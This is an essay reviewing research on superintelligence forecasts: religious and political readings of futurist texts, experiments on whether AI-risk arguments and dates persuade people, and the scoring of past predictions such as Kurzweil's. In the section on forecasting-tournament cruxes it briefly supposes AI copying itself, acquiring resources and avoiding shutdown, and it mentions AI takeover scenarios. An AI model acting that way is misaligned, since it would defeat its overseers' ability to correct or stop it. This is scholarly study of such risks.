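Most people encounter forecasts of superintelligence in books, essays and manifestos, not through the communities that produce them. Scholars of religion, politics and technology have read these texts closely to find out what their authors assume and whose authority the texts strengthen. Close reading can show how a writer tries to make a forecast persuasive, but not whether it persuaded anyone, and most of these studies concern a few famous authors.

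### Apocalypse without God

In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing: alienation from the present world, hope for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of people to live there in purified bodies. He found all three in popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. In these books, the source of alienation is the body, which learns slowly, forgets and dies. The new world is cyberspace, which people will enter by "uploading", or copying their minds into machines.

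Geraci's *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010) draws further parallels with religion. Moravec and Kurzweil expect future computers to simulate dead people so accurately that the copies would be as good as the originals, which amounts to resurrection. They also think evolution guarantees this outcome, much as God's plan does in the Book of Revelation. Amarasingam's *Transcending Technology* (2008) similarly calls futurology a new religious movement, with charismatic leaders, authoritative texts and an idea of salvation.

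In Religion Dispatches' *The Cult of Kurzweil*, Geraci also points to bodily practices, most of which are meant to keep a believer alive until uploading becomes possible. These practices are the closest these books come to the idea of a chosen few, but the parallel is weak because a sceptic who stayed healthy would also live until then.

Some transhumanists accept the comparison to religion. In *Apologia for Transhumanist Religion*, published in a transhumanist journal, Jordan (2006) discussed how such religions might be designed. When a documentary maker asked Kurzweil whether God exists, he replied "Not yet". Some writing since Kurzweil's books has kept the religious tone. The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the Intelligence Age* (2026) compares the repeated "We believe" of Marc Andreessen's 2023 manifesto to a creed.

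The religious reading fits hopeful texts better than fearful ones. In his later book on AI in India and the United States, excerpted by ThePrint, Geraci uses "apocalyptic" only for stories in which the end of this world leads to a better one. A forecast that AI will kill everyone doesn't meet that definition, because no better world follows. Singler found hope and despair together in fieldwork among transhumanists, but MIRI's recent warnings offer little that resembles redemption.

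Geraci also claims that the desire to upload minds comes from the West's apocalyptic traditions. His main evidence is a contrast with Japan, where Shinto priests blessed early factory robots and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots share in the Buddha-nature. But the two countries differ in many other ways, and the Japanese examples mostly concern robots at work, not superintelligence. The three elements are also broad enough to fit a public health campaigner, who deplores disease, hopes for a better world and wants people to have healthier bodies.

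Geraci argues that these ideas matter whether or not they are plausible, because they influence public spending. Kurzweil spoke to Congress in favour of a nanotechnology bill that became law in 2003, and a congressional committee discussed the singularity in a 2007 report. Geraci credits Kurzweil and other advocates with doubling nanotechnology funding, but he doesn't separate their effect from that of the ordinary hope that nanotechnology would create new industries. He even counts a 2008 special issue of the engineers' magazine *IEEE Spectrum* as a sign of influence, although most of its contributors thought the singularity was remote or impossible.

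None of these parallels makes a forecast false. Kurzweil's figures for computing speed per dollar are right or wrong regardless of his hopes, though nobody knows how to test his belief that the universe will wake up. The parallels are a reason to check forecasts most carefully when forecasters predict something they badly want, such as an end to death within their lifetimes.

### Three imagined futures

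Taillandier (2021), in *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, identifies three traditions among these writers, each with its own vision of the future, where the religious reading sees only one. The study draws on mainly American sources about cryonics, nanotechnology and superintelligence since the 1960s. The three traditions differ over who makes history. In the Promethean future, individuals use technology to remake themselves without limit. In the spontaneous future, nobody is in charge, and progress emerges from markets, which combine knowledge that no planner could collect. The scalar future depends on adding up people's interests over a very long period and acting on the total.

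The three groups have different uses for a forecast date. FM-2030 could compare his date with his own life expectancy. An Extropian who trusted the market had little to plan, apart from keeping governments out of the way. The scalar future suits longtermists, who hold that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics. They need probabilities to weigh those effects, so they have more use for a forecast as a planning tool than the other two groups do.

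People do not always fit into a single category. Yudkowsky, for example, moved from the Extropians to a concern with humanity's long-term survival. *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, a companion essay by Taillandier, describes a similar range across the movement, from libertarian visions of revolutionary change to a conservative concern with preserving civilisation.

### The TESCREAL dispute

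Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres think the similarities matter more than the differences. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (which looks forward to intelligence spreading through the universe), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents their 2024 paper as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal in AI.

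Gebru and Torres trace the values behind the goal of building AGI to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, which tried to "improve" the population by controlling who had children. They argue that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and class prejudice remain widespread in the AGI movement, and that its members talk about "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability for systems that harm marginalised people and concentrate power. They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which can have safety protocols, instead of a machine meant to know everything.

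Good evidence supports part of this ancestry. The early transhumanist Julian Huxley was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* considers selecting embryos for intelligence as one route to smarter minds. Critics call such selection eugenics even when parents make the choice, while supporters say parental choice is very different from state coercion.

The weakest part of the TESCREAL argument is its bundling of seven movements. Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* examines the seven labels separately and finds, for example, that cosmism is nearly a synonym for Extropianism. James Hughes, who directs a transhumanist institute, and Eli Sennesh, a Vanderbilt University researcher, compare the idea to a conspiracy theory. In Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), they discuss what is wrong with the acronym and what an alternative futurism might look like.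 *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* calls transhumanism "schismatic" and observes that Bostrom and Kurzweil contradict central ideas of the Extropian Max More.

"Conspiracy theory" is too strong a term, since several of the labels clearly fit both Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and a secret plan isn't needed to explain why. But surveys of effective altruists suggest that the labels overlap more among leaders than among members.

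The bundle has also changed over time. In Mindplex's *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, R.U. Sirius, who edited a transhumanist magazine from 2007 to 2010, recalls hearing mostly about longer lives and hardly ever about sacrificing present people for future ones. Torres, who took part in the interview, agreed.

Disreputable origins don't make an idea wrong. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical concept of correlation, which researchers of every political persuasion still use. Such origins are a better reason to ask whether old prejudices survive in current work, but answering that requires evidence about the current work. There are also strong explanations for the pursuit of AGI other than eugenics. The founders of AI research wanted machines with general intelligence in the 1950s, before most of these movements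 existed, and today's investors have the simpler motive of profit. The advice to build systems for defined tasks doesn't depend on this history, and engineers can judge it on its merits.

### A dispute about history

In 1909 the American historian Henry Adams predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. He started from the rate at which coal production doubled. If people eventually date the singularity to the mid-2020s, his date will have been roughly right, though his reasoning did not involve computers.

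Fisher and Severini argue that disputes about AGI are still mostly disagreements about history and technological change in general. They divide transformationalists and sceptics into strong and weak groups by degree of certainty. Strong transformationalists such as Kurzweil think a transformation is inevitable, while weak ones such as Bostrom think it is likely. Weak sceptics also make long-range predictions but expect slower growth. Strong sceptics doubt that anyone can usefully make such predictions. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, refused to estimate AI's effects more than ten years ahead.

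According to Fisher and Severini, the camps are divided by three questions that science can't settle. The first is whether something non-biological can be intelligent, and how anyone would know. The second is how long a stretch of history can support a prediction. The third is whether innovations will outpace the bottlenecks that hold progress back, leading to something like the singularity, or fall behind them, leading to stagnation. This last question is close to the argument over Yudkowsky's *k*, applied to the whole economy.

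Some of this disagreement is less philosophical than Fisher and Severini suggest. They quote Acemoglu's argument that systems which learn from people won't perform better than people. AI has since solved mathematical problems that no one had been able to solve, so evidence has settled at least part of the disagreement. Whether a philosopher would call a machine intelligent also matters less than it seems, because a machine that can do AI research could start a feedback loop either way.

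They also overstate what a believer in AGI has to prove. They write that anyone who expects it soon must defend exponential progress and the assumption that history keeps much the same pattern over the long term. Kurzweil does have to defend these claims, because he extends his curve back to the Big Bang. Someone who extrapolates from a few years of measured improvement in language models only has to argue that the trend will last a little longer.

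Fisher and Severini's warning about inevitability is more persuasive. Companies and governments that believe AGI is inevitable have a strong reason to build it first, and their race then makes it more likely, a self-fulfilling prophecy. Fisher and Severini therefore want historians, philosophers and political theorists to count as experts on AI's future alongside computer scientists.

### Visions that institutions adopt

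The most common term in the study of such beliefs, "sociotechnical imaginaries", comes from Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, scholars of science and technology. They define these as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people think science and technology can bring about. They developed the idea by comparing countries. In the 1950s, for instance, the American government promoted nuclear power as "Atoms for Peace". A private hope becomes an imaginary only if institutions adopt it and keep acting it out in public, until one possible future starts to look like the only one.

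*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three such visions through one text each. MIRI's *The Problem* warns of extinction and calls for an international halt or strict control. Andreessen's manifesto celebrates growth and claims that more technology can solve any material problem. DAIR's research philosophy describes a hoped-for future in which communities design their own technology and can refuse it. The critics of AI prophecy therefore also have an imagined future, with its own heroes and villains.

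Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three groups present AI's path as predetermined and thereby narrow the political choices. The paper's own evidence doesn't support this very well. MIRI would have no reason to ask for a halt if it thought nothing could stop AI, and DAIR explicitly says that people can reject AI. Oldenburg and Papyshev also suggest that critical scholars regard regulation as futile, but they credit the same scholars with influencing the European Union's AI Act.

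Oldenburg and Papyshev cite better evidence, from a larger body of texts, that governments share the belief in inevitability. Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach studied policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, and found that all four governments described AI as an inevitable and disruptive force but drew different political conclusions.

### Two essays by chief executives

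Barkett applies the idea of imaginaries to companies. In September 2024 Altman published *The Intelligence Age*, an essay of about 1,000 words. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, about ten times as long, followed in October. Altman writes confidently, while Amodei hedges and works through one field of science after another, but Barkett finds the same four rhetorical moves in both essays.

In the "self-exemption move", a writer rejects the role of prophet and then adopts it. Amodei criticises people who talk about AI "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", then predicts cures for most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan. Barkett distinguishes this from ordinary caution, which would narrow the later claims. Barkett's only example from Altman is an admission that AI "will not be an entirely positive story". That concedes a risk but doesn't reject the role of prophet,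 so the move appears only in Amodei's essay.

"Teleological naturalization" makes AGI look like the next stage of history, though it results from decisions by particular companies and investors. Altman lists the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages and describes the path to the next one as "paved with compute, energy, and human will". For Amodei, AI speeds up a journey to democracy and the rule of law, "where humanity was already headed". Both men leave some room for choice, since Altman's path requires human will and Amodei writes "if not inevitably" just before that phrase.

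In the third move Barkett identifies, "qualified acknowledgment", a writer admits a problem without letting it change the conclusion. Altman accepts that AI will disrupt jobs but has "no fear that we'll run out of things to do". Amodei lists limits on what intelligence alone can achieve, such as the time experiments take and the need for data. Barkett thinks this list mainly makes Amodei's optimism look calculated. But the limits also affect Amodei's main prediction. He predicts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, a tenfold acceleration, and the limits are his reason for not predicting far more.

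"Implicit indispensability" means that a company becomes essential to the future without appearing as a business. Neither essay discusses competitors, revenue or investors. Amodei mentions Anthropic only twice and ends by hoping that "we" can play "some small role". Barkett points out that "we" can mean humanity or the company, and treats the modesty as a way of claiming authority. Open boasting would presumably also have counted as claiming authority, so it's hard to imagine an essay by the head of an AI company that this reading wouldn't fit.

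Barkett concludes more broadly that these companies' position pushes their leaders towards the same rhetoric. The similarity needs explaining because competitors have good reasons to sound different. Barkett accepts that imitation and the wish to reassure investors may partly explain it, but adds that such essays also help create the role of trusted guide to the future, which the companies can then fill.

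Two essays are too few to establish this, and they aren't independent, because Amodei used to work with Altman at OpenAI. Barkett also has no comparison group, and argues that no other company is in quite the same position, which protects the theory from counterexamples. A better test would have readers who don't know what result to expect apply the four definitions to essays by the heads of other AI laboratories and of companies in fields such as nuclear fusion.

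Another test would compare different documents from one company. Barkett wants forums in which AI companies must appear as commercial actors, and a stock market prospectus such as Anthropic's is already one. If the four moves do not appear in such documents, they may come from the genre of the visionary essay more than from the company's position.

Barkett says that the analysis concerns how the essays work, not how readers receive them, and that it doesn't show Altman or Amodei to be wrong about AGI. A reader might finish *Machines of Loving Grace* inspired, suspicious or better informed about biology.

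### Promises too distant to check

Ordinary technology hype is short-lived. Promoters warn that an opportunity is about to close, investors rush in, and disappointment often follows. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, thinks AGI hype doesn't follow this pattern. "Deep hype" promises to transform civilisation in "an undefined future", so its promises are "nearly impossible to verify in the present" and continue to attract money and attention.

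In this account, uncertainty sustains deep hype. Four kinds of uncertainty concern AGI itself: what it is, what it will be used for, when it will come and how it will make money. Five more concern its consequences for governance, the economy, geopolitics, human survival and ethics. Promoters fill these gaps with "sociotechnical fictions", imagined technologies that people take seriously because they appear in scientific and technical settings. In spring 2025, OpenAI raised up to $40 billion although there was no agreed definition of AGI.

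The paper has several weaknesses. Belsunces Gonçalves calls AGI a fiction because it "is not technically feasible", but earlier he describes its feasibility as disputed. He counts Yudkowsky among the "cyberlibertarians", who want to keep governments away from technology, although Yudkowsky has called for governments to shut down advanced AI development. He also says the 2023 letter calling for a pause came six days after Altman's Senate testimony, but it came nearly two months before.

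The claim about verification fits some forecasts much better than others, as his own examples show. In 2011 Shane Legg gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. In 2024 Altman thought superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days", which means between 2030 and 2038 if "a few" is two to five. Amodei wrote that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. These forecasts all give a timeframe, and people have already graded some of the dated claims in *AI 2027*.

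A number doesn't always make a forecast checkable, though. Altman added that superintelligence might take longer, and Amodei said the same of powerful AI, so a late arrival wouldn't prove either of them wrong. Nor would it disprove Legg's 50% forecast. The most precise definition Belsunces Gonçalves mentions is financial. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to treat AGI as achieved once it could generate at least $100 billion in profits. An accountant could check that, but profit is a poor measure of intelligence.

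Even within one essay, some promises are easier to test than others. If powerful AI arrives, doctors will be able to see within ten years whether most infectious diseases have become curable. A doubled lifespan would take much longer to confirm, because somebody would have to live to about 150. The term "deep hype" best fits forecasts with no date, such as the claim in AI researcher Ben Goertzel's *Cosmist Manifesto* that humans "will spread to the stars and roam the universe".

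## Experiments: whether forecasts and arguments change minds

An experiment, unlike a close reading, can show whether a forecast persuades anyone. Researchers either measure people's opinions before and after showing them an argument or a predicted date, or compare the opinions of people who saw it with those of people who didn't. Few researchers have done this for advanced AI, and their methods range from showing people a few headlines to organising months of debate.

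### Four months of debate

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats, and 80 superforecasters with strong records on short-term forecasts. Participants forecast alone, then in teams from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's reasoning. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward the forecaster, so the organisers also encouraged explanations that helped other people forecast better. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, an organiser, said that policy debates about AI already rest on forecasts that people rarely state, and that he wanted to make them explicit.

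Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that AI experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views. The median expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups underestimated AI progress and superforecasters did so by more, so their general skill did not give them an advantage on AI.

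Karger and colleagues think this result would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as ideal reasoners should, but less puzzling if they mostly looked for confirmation and felt freer to do so because nobody would soon prove them wrong. They support this by reporting that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. However, anyone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it is much more capable would sincerely forecast the same pattern. Karger and colleagues also found that the strongest believers overestimated other people's long-range forecasts, which is better evidence for their explanation. These believers may have assumed that most informed people agreed with them.

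Some readers suspected the debate had been too shallow. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander discussed why the experts and superforecasters had failed to converge. He thought many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about AI before, and had to absorb them while forecasting a dozen other things. Peter McCluskey, who took part, admitted he had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten some smart people thought recent AI progress was hype, and he wasn't ready to argue with them.

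### The search for cruxes

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe a follow-up that covered only AI and gave people more time. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The sceptics read essays by Holden Karnofsky and questioned experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side and tried to summarise that person's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

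They were forecasting an "existential catastrophe", which meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The table gives each side's median forecasts for this and for some related questions.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (start) | 0.10% | 25% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (end) | 0.12% | 20% |
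| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI beats people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The debate caused little of even this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because of how politicians and the public responded after OpenAI released GPT-4. A fourth had moved some probability to scenarios in which AI takes over but people survive, which didn't count as an existential catastrophe. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error. The sceptics' median forecast rose slightly, while their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

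The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their long-term forecasts. They and the organisers wrote about 250. The organisers picked 33 for ten-minute forecasts and four for about an hour's work each. Participants estimated how likely each event was and what they would think about AI risk if it happened. Both estimates matter because an event that would change someone's mind completely is still a poor crux if it almost certainly won't occur.

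Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a fairly good crux with a concerned participant whose forecast starts at 25%. An event with a 20% chance of happening would lower the forecast to 6.2%. If it doesn't happen, the forecast rises to 29.7%. The two forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, average to the original 25% (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25), as they must if the person is consistent, but the person would learn something either way.

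One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics didn't find theoretical arguments for such behaviour convincing, but a demonstration would worry them. The concerned group would be reassured if years of progress passed without such a demonstration. Yet on average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

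The two sides agreed that AI would very probably surpass people at most mental work this century. They disagreed about how soon it would go far beyond human abilities, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Behind these disagreements, the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals after people arrived. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability, which fill much of the public debate about timelines, were not strong cruxes. A person could therefore accept a much earlier date for AGI and remain unconvinced that it would lead to extinction.

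Some sceptics thought the remaining gap mattered little for policy. One saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying than to a 25% chance, because both were far too high.

The choice of participants made agreement unlikely. The organisers chose sceptics whose forecasts were still below 1% after months of argument in the tournament. They found the concerned participants through effective altruists and the staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. People with less settled opinions might have changed their forecasts more.

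The result is also less unusual than it looks. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars in other fields who had worked with their opponents whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated. Many of those scholars had run new studies together, whereas the people debating AI mostly had only arguments and existing evidence.

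For each side, one of the most informative cruxes was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people would take a change of mind among those they trust as a sign of new evidence, but they can't rule out conformity. Either way, members may respond to a revised forecast from a respected colleague but not to the same argument from an opponent.

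### One talk or one argument

Newcomers seem easier to persuade, at least briefly. In March 2026 Nate Soares of MIRI spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on the case that advanced AI could cause extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised objections for 35 minutes, before the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered the same survey before and after.

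Kestin and Soares report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that the median estimate of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. This overstates the change, because people chose from wide ranges and the median moved from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The mean rose by only about 6 points, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. Nine of the 15 people who knew a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

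The study had no control group, and people who have just heard a speaker may give the answer he seems to want, even anonymously. Soares, who gave the talk, also co-wrote the study. The difference between newcomers and experts is still informative, since both groups heard the same talk and started with similar estimates. But Kestin and Soares didn't question people again later, so the newcomers may have returned to their earlier estimates.

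Katja Grace and Nathan Young found a much smaller effect when people read an argument on their own. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024), Grace describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans in total. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, and estimated again. In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. In an earlier poll that listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and only seven raised them.

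One of the eleven arguments was a decoy that claimed only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. Readers rated it the third most compelling, but it was among the worst at raising their estimates. People's ratings of an argument are therefore a poor guide to whether it changed their minds.

The argument from expert opinion did worst of all. A commenter suggested that this was because it cited a risk of around 5%, which gave the many readers who had started with a higher estimate a reason to worry less. The average starting estimate was 24% and the median was 11%. If the commenter is right, a forecast that alarms people who had never considered the danger can reassure people who already had.

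### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics worry that extinction forecasts do persuade people. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their allies argued in 2023 that such talk distracts from harm companies are already doing. That year the editors of *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and also warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

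The argument is that dramatic warnings take up much of people's limited attention. Problems such as biased hiring software would then get less money and regulation, which suits the companies responsible. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether the warnings make ordinary readers less concerned about present harms.

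Three experiments between February and June 2024 included 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the style the same across topics. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely this was within ten years and how large the impact would be.

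Existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. Ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harm did not fall and, if anything, rose slightly. The May experiment gave the distraction argument some support. People who read existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed significance after a correction for the large number of tests. When Hoes and Gilardi repeated the measurement in June, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been due to chance.

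In every group, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. The ten-year limit probably explains part of this, since someone who fears a catastrophe in 2060 should rate it unlikely by 2034. But the limit was the same for all participants, so it doesn't undermine the comparison between those who read different headlines.

These experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which readers who worry about extinction stop worrying about discrimination. They can't settle whether warnings about extinction draw institutions away from work on discrimination. A reader can rate both dangers as serious, but foundations and parliaments have to divide limited money and debating time between them. Ministers may also hear about AI far more often from advisers and lobbyists than from headlines. Testing the effect on institutions would require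 budgets, staffing and legislative agendas from before and after the warnings of 2023, along with an estimate of what would have happened without those warnings. A donor who funds alignment research might never have funded work on discrimination, whereas reassigning a civil servant from bias to bioweapons clearly takes someone away from work on bias. Alarm could also help both causes if it persuades a government to create a well-staffed AI regulator.

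### Changing the date

Unlike Hoes and Gilardi, who varied the kind of danger, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang varied its date. Their experiment with 2,440 American adults, described in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), is the most direct test so far of whether a shorter timeline makes people more willing to act. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a control group received no timeline. Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory, which concerns how people's sense of time shapes their judgements of risk. Their results challenge the assumption that a threat wins more public support for action when it feels closer.

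Shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for a universal basic income, money for retraining or limits on automation. Reading any of the three forecasts made people somewhat more concerned about unemployment from technology, but no more likely to support these policies.

Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised people's worry about losing jobs, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Menon and Zhang suggest that it may have seemed more credible than a warning of imminent disruption. They ran the survey in March 2024, when 2026 was less than two years away. This explanation is plausible but untested, because they didn't ask how much people believed the forecasts. The result also doesn't establish that the 2060 forecast worries people more than the 2026 one, because two effects can be almost the same size even if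 only one is statistically significant.

Some participants may already have expected rapid change. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys from 2023 in which the median American forecast for sentient AI, meaning AI that can have feelings, was only five years away, and 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than people. A date of 2030 would hardly surprise someone with these opinions, and their support for strict rules could not increase much. The experiment might turn out differently in Sweden, where Fors Connolly and colleagues found that even the minority who expected human-level AI tended to think it was more than 20 years away.

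With about 610 people in each group, the experiment could also easily have missed a difference smaller than a sixth of the typical spread in people's answers. It measured opinions about government policy, not whether a nearer date would make someone change jobs, save less or give money to a campaign. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring behaviour by recording whether people signed real petitions on Change.org. Their experiment, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, concerned AI's economic effects rather than its arrival date.

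### Readers and recruits

A movement can gain recruits without persuading the average reader. If a forecast reached a million people and led one in 10,000 to change careers, it would produce 100 recruits, about a tenth of the full-time AI safety workforce that Stephen McAleese estimated for 2025. A random sample of 2,440 of those readers would have a 78% chance of including none of the recruits. Menon and Zhang's result therefore gives reason to doubt that short timelines will win over voters, but it is little evidence about recruitment.

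Recruits also encounter forecasts differently from participants in experiments. A student in an AI safety club may hear similar dates every week from friends, speakers and possible employers. A student who doubts those dates risks losing friends and job prospects, while a survey participant who reads one paragraph from a stranger risks neither. The tournament lasted for months, but participants could stop talking to the opponents on their teams when it ended.

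Experimenters could study these influences in an introductory course on AI. They could randomly give some students the median date from the survey of AI safety leaders, 2033, and others the date from the survey of AI researchers, 2047, and explain what the respondents were predicting. Half of the students given each date would discuss the forecast every week, and the rest would read the same material alone. A year later, the experimenters would ask the students about their jobs, donations and savings as well as their beliefs. If the date made no difference but the weekly discussions did, the students would have been responding more to one another than to the forecast.

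## Scored predictions: how accurate the forecasts have been

Experiments can show whether a forecast changes people's minds, but no one can check whether it was right until its date arrives. Graders can't yet score a forecast of superintelligence in 2035, so they use older forecasts whose dates have passed and smaller milestones that forecasters expected along the way.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

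The oldest large record comes from inside the movement. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute searched the literature back to 1950 and collected 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) turned each of the 95 into a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range and the 50% year if the predictor named a year with a 50% chance.

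Predicted dates for human-level AI were often fifty years apart. Of the 95 predictions, 34 placed it 16 to 25 years away, the most common range. The usual explanation is that such a date is close enough to make a researcher's work look relevant but too distant to be proved wrong during the researcher's career.

This pattern is a poor argument against any particular forecast. Someone who said "twenty years" in 1965 was badly wrong, but someone who said it in 2010 was predicting 2030, close to the 2033 median that AI safety leaders gave in February 2026. Someone who always answers "twenty years" will eventually make a good forecast, so one such forecast deserves little credit.

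Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the rest, and suspected that newer predictions suffered from the same errors. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because a prediction could count as failed only if its date had passed by 2012, and those with later dates could not yet be checked.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular jibe that believers expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly named this the Maes-Garreau law in 2007, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. Of the 55 predictions for which Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) put human-level AI within five years before or after the predictor's expected death.

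AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports another test of whether people expect AI to arrive at the end of their own lives. If everyone did, 30-year-olds would expect to wait about 40 years longer than 70-year-olds, and age would correlate almost perfectly with a shorter wait. The actual correlation was −0.017, which is practically zero.

Both tests concern human-level AI, which wouldn't by itself keep anyone alive. Maes reportedly found the pattern in predictions about uploading minds, which might keep people alive, but nobody saved her data. Kelly's small search for predictions of the singularity showed only that many people expect to live to see it. Wishful thinking may still affect predicted dates, though not in the precise way the law describes.

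One of Armstrong and Sotala's main findings, that experts' predicted dates were indistinguishable from non-experts', was a mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace 2016) traced it to a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, as opposed to a model or an argument, not whether the predictor was an expert. Kurzweil, Good and Brooks therefore appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with Grace.

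When Armstrong regrouped the predictions, 54% of those from AGI researchers put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% of those from other AI researchers. The gap doesn't show which group was right. It also doesn't show that expertise leads to earlier dates, because people who expect AGI soon have more reason to choose it as a career.

Armstrong and Sotala's better reason to doubt the experts came from research on expertise in general. People judge well when they do the same task many times and soon learn how they did. A person who forecasts the arrival of human-level AI may do it once or twice in a lifetime and never find out whether the forecast was right.

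### Five grades for Kurzweil

Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contains well over a hundred predictions for 2009, an unusually large set to grade. In early 2010 he counted 108 of them and judged 102 correct or "essentially correct", meaning that he expected them to come true within a few years. That October, in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), he counted 147, passed 127 and called only three wrong.

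In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) split the same predictions into 172 statements. Nine volunteers he recruited and a separate group on the volunteering site Youtopia graded them on a five-point scale from true to false. In *futurist predictions*, Dan Luu later checked a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions that an admirer had cited as proof of Kurzweil's accuracy.

| Grader | Material | Judged right |
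|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 108 predictions | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 predictions | 86% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 statements | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172 statements | 30% |
| Luu | List on Wikipedia | 7% |

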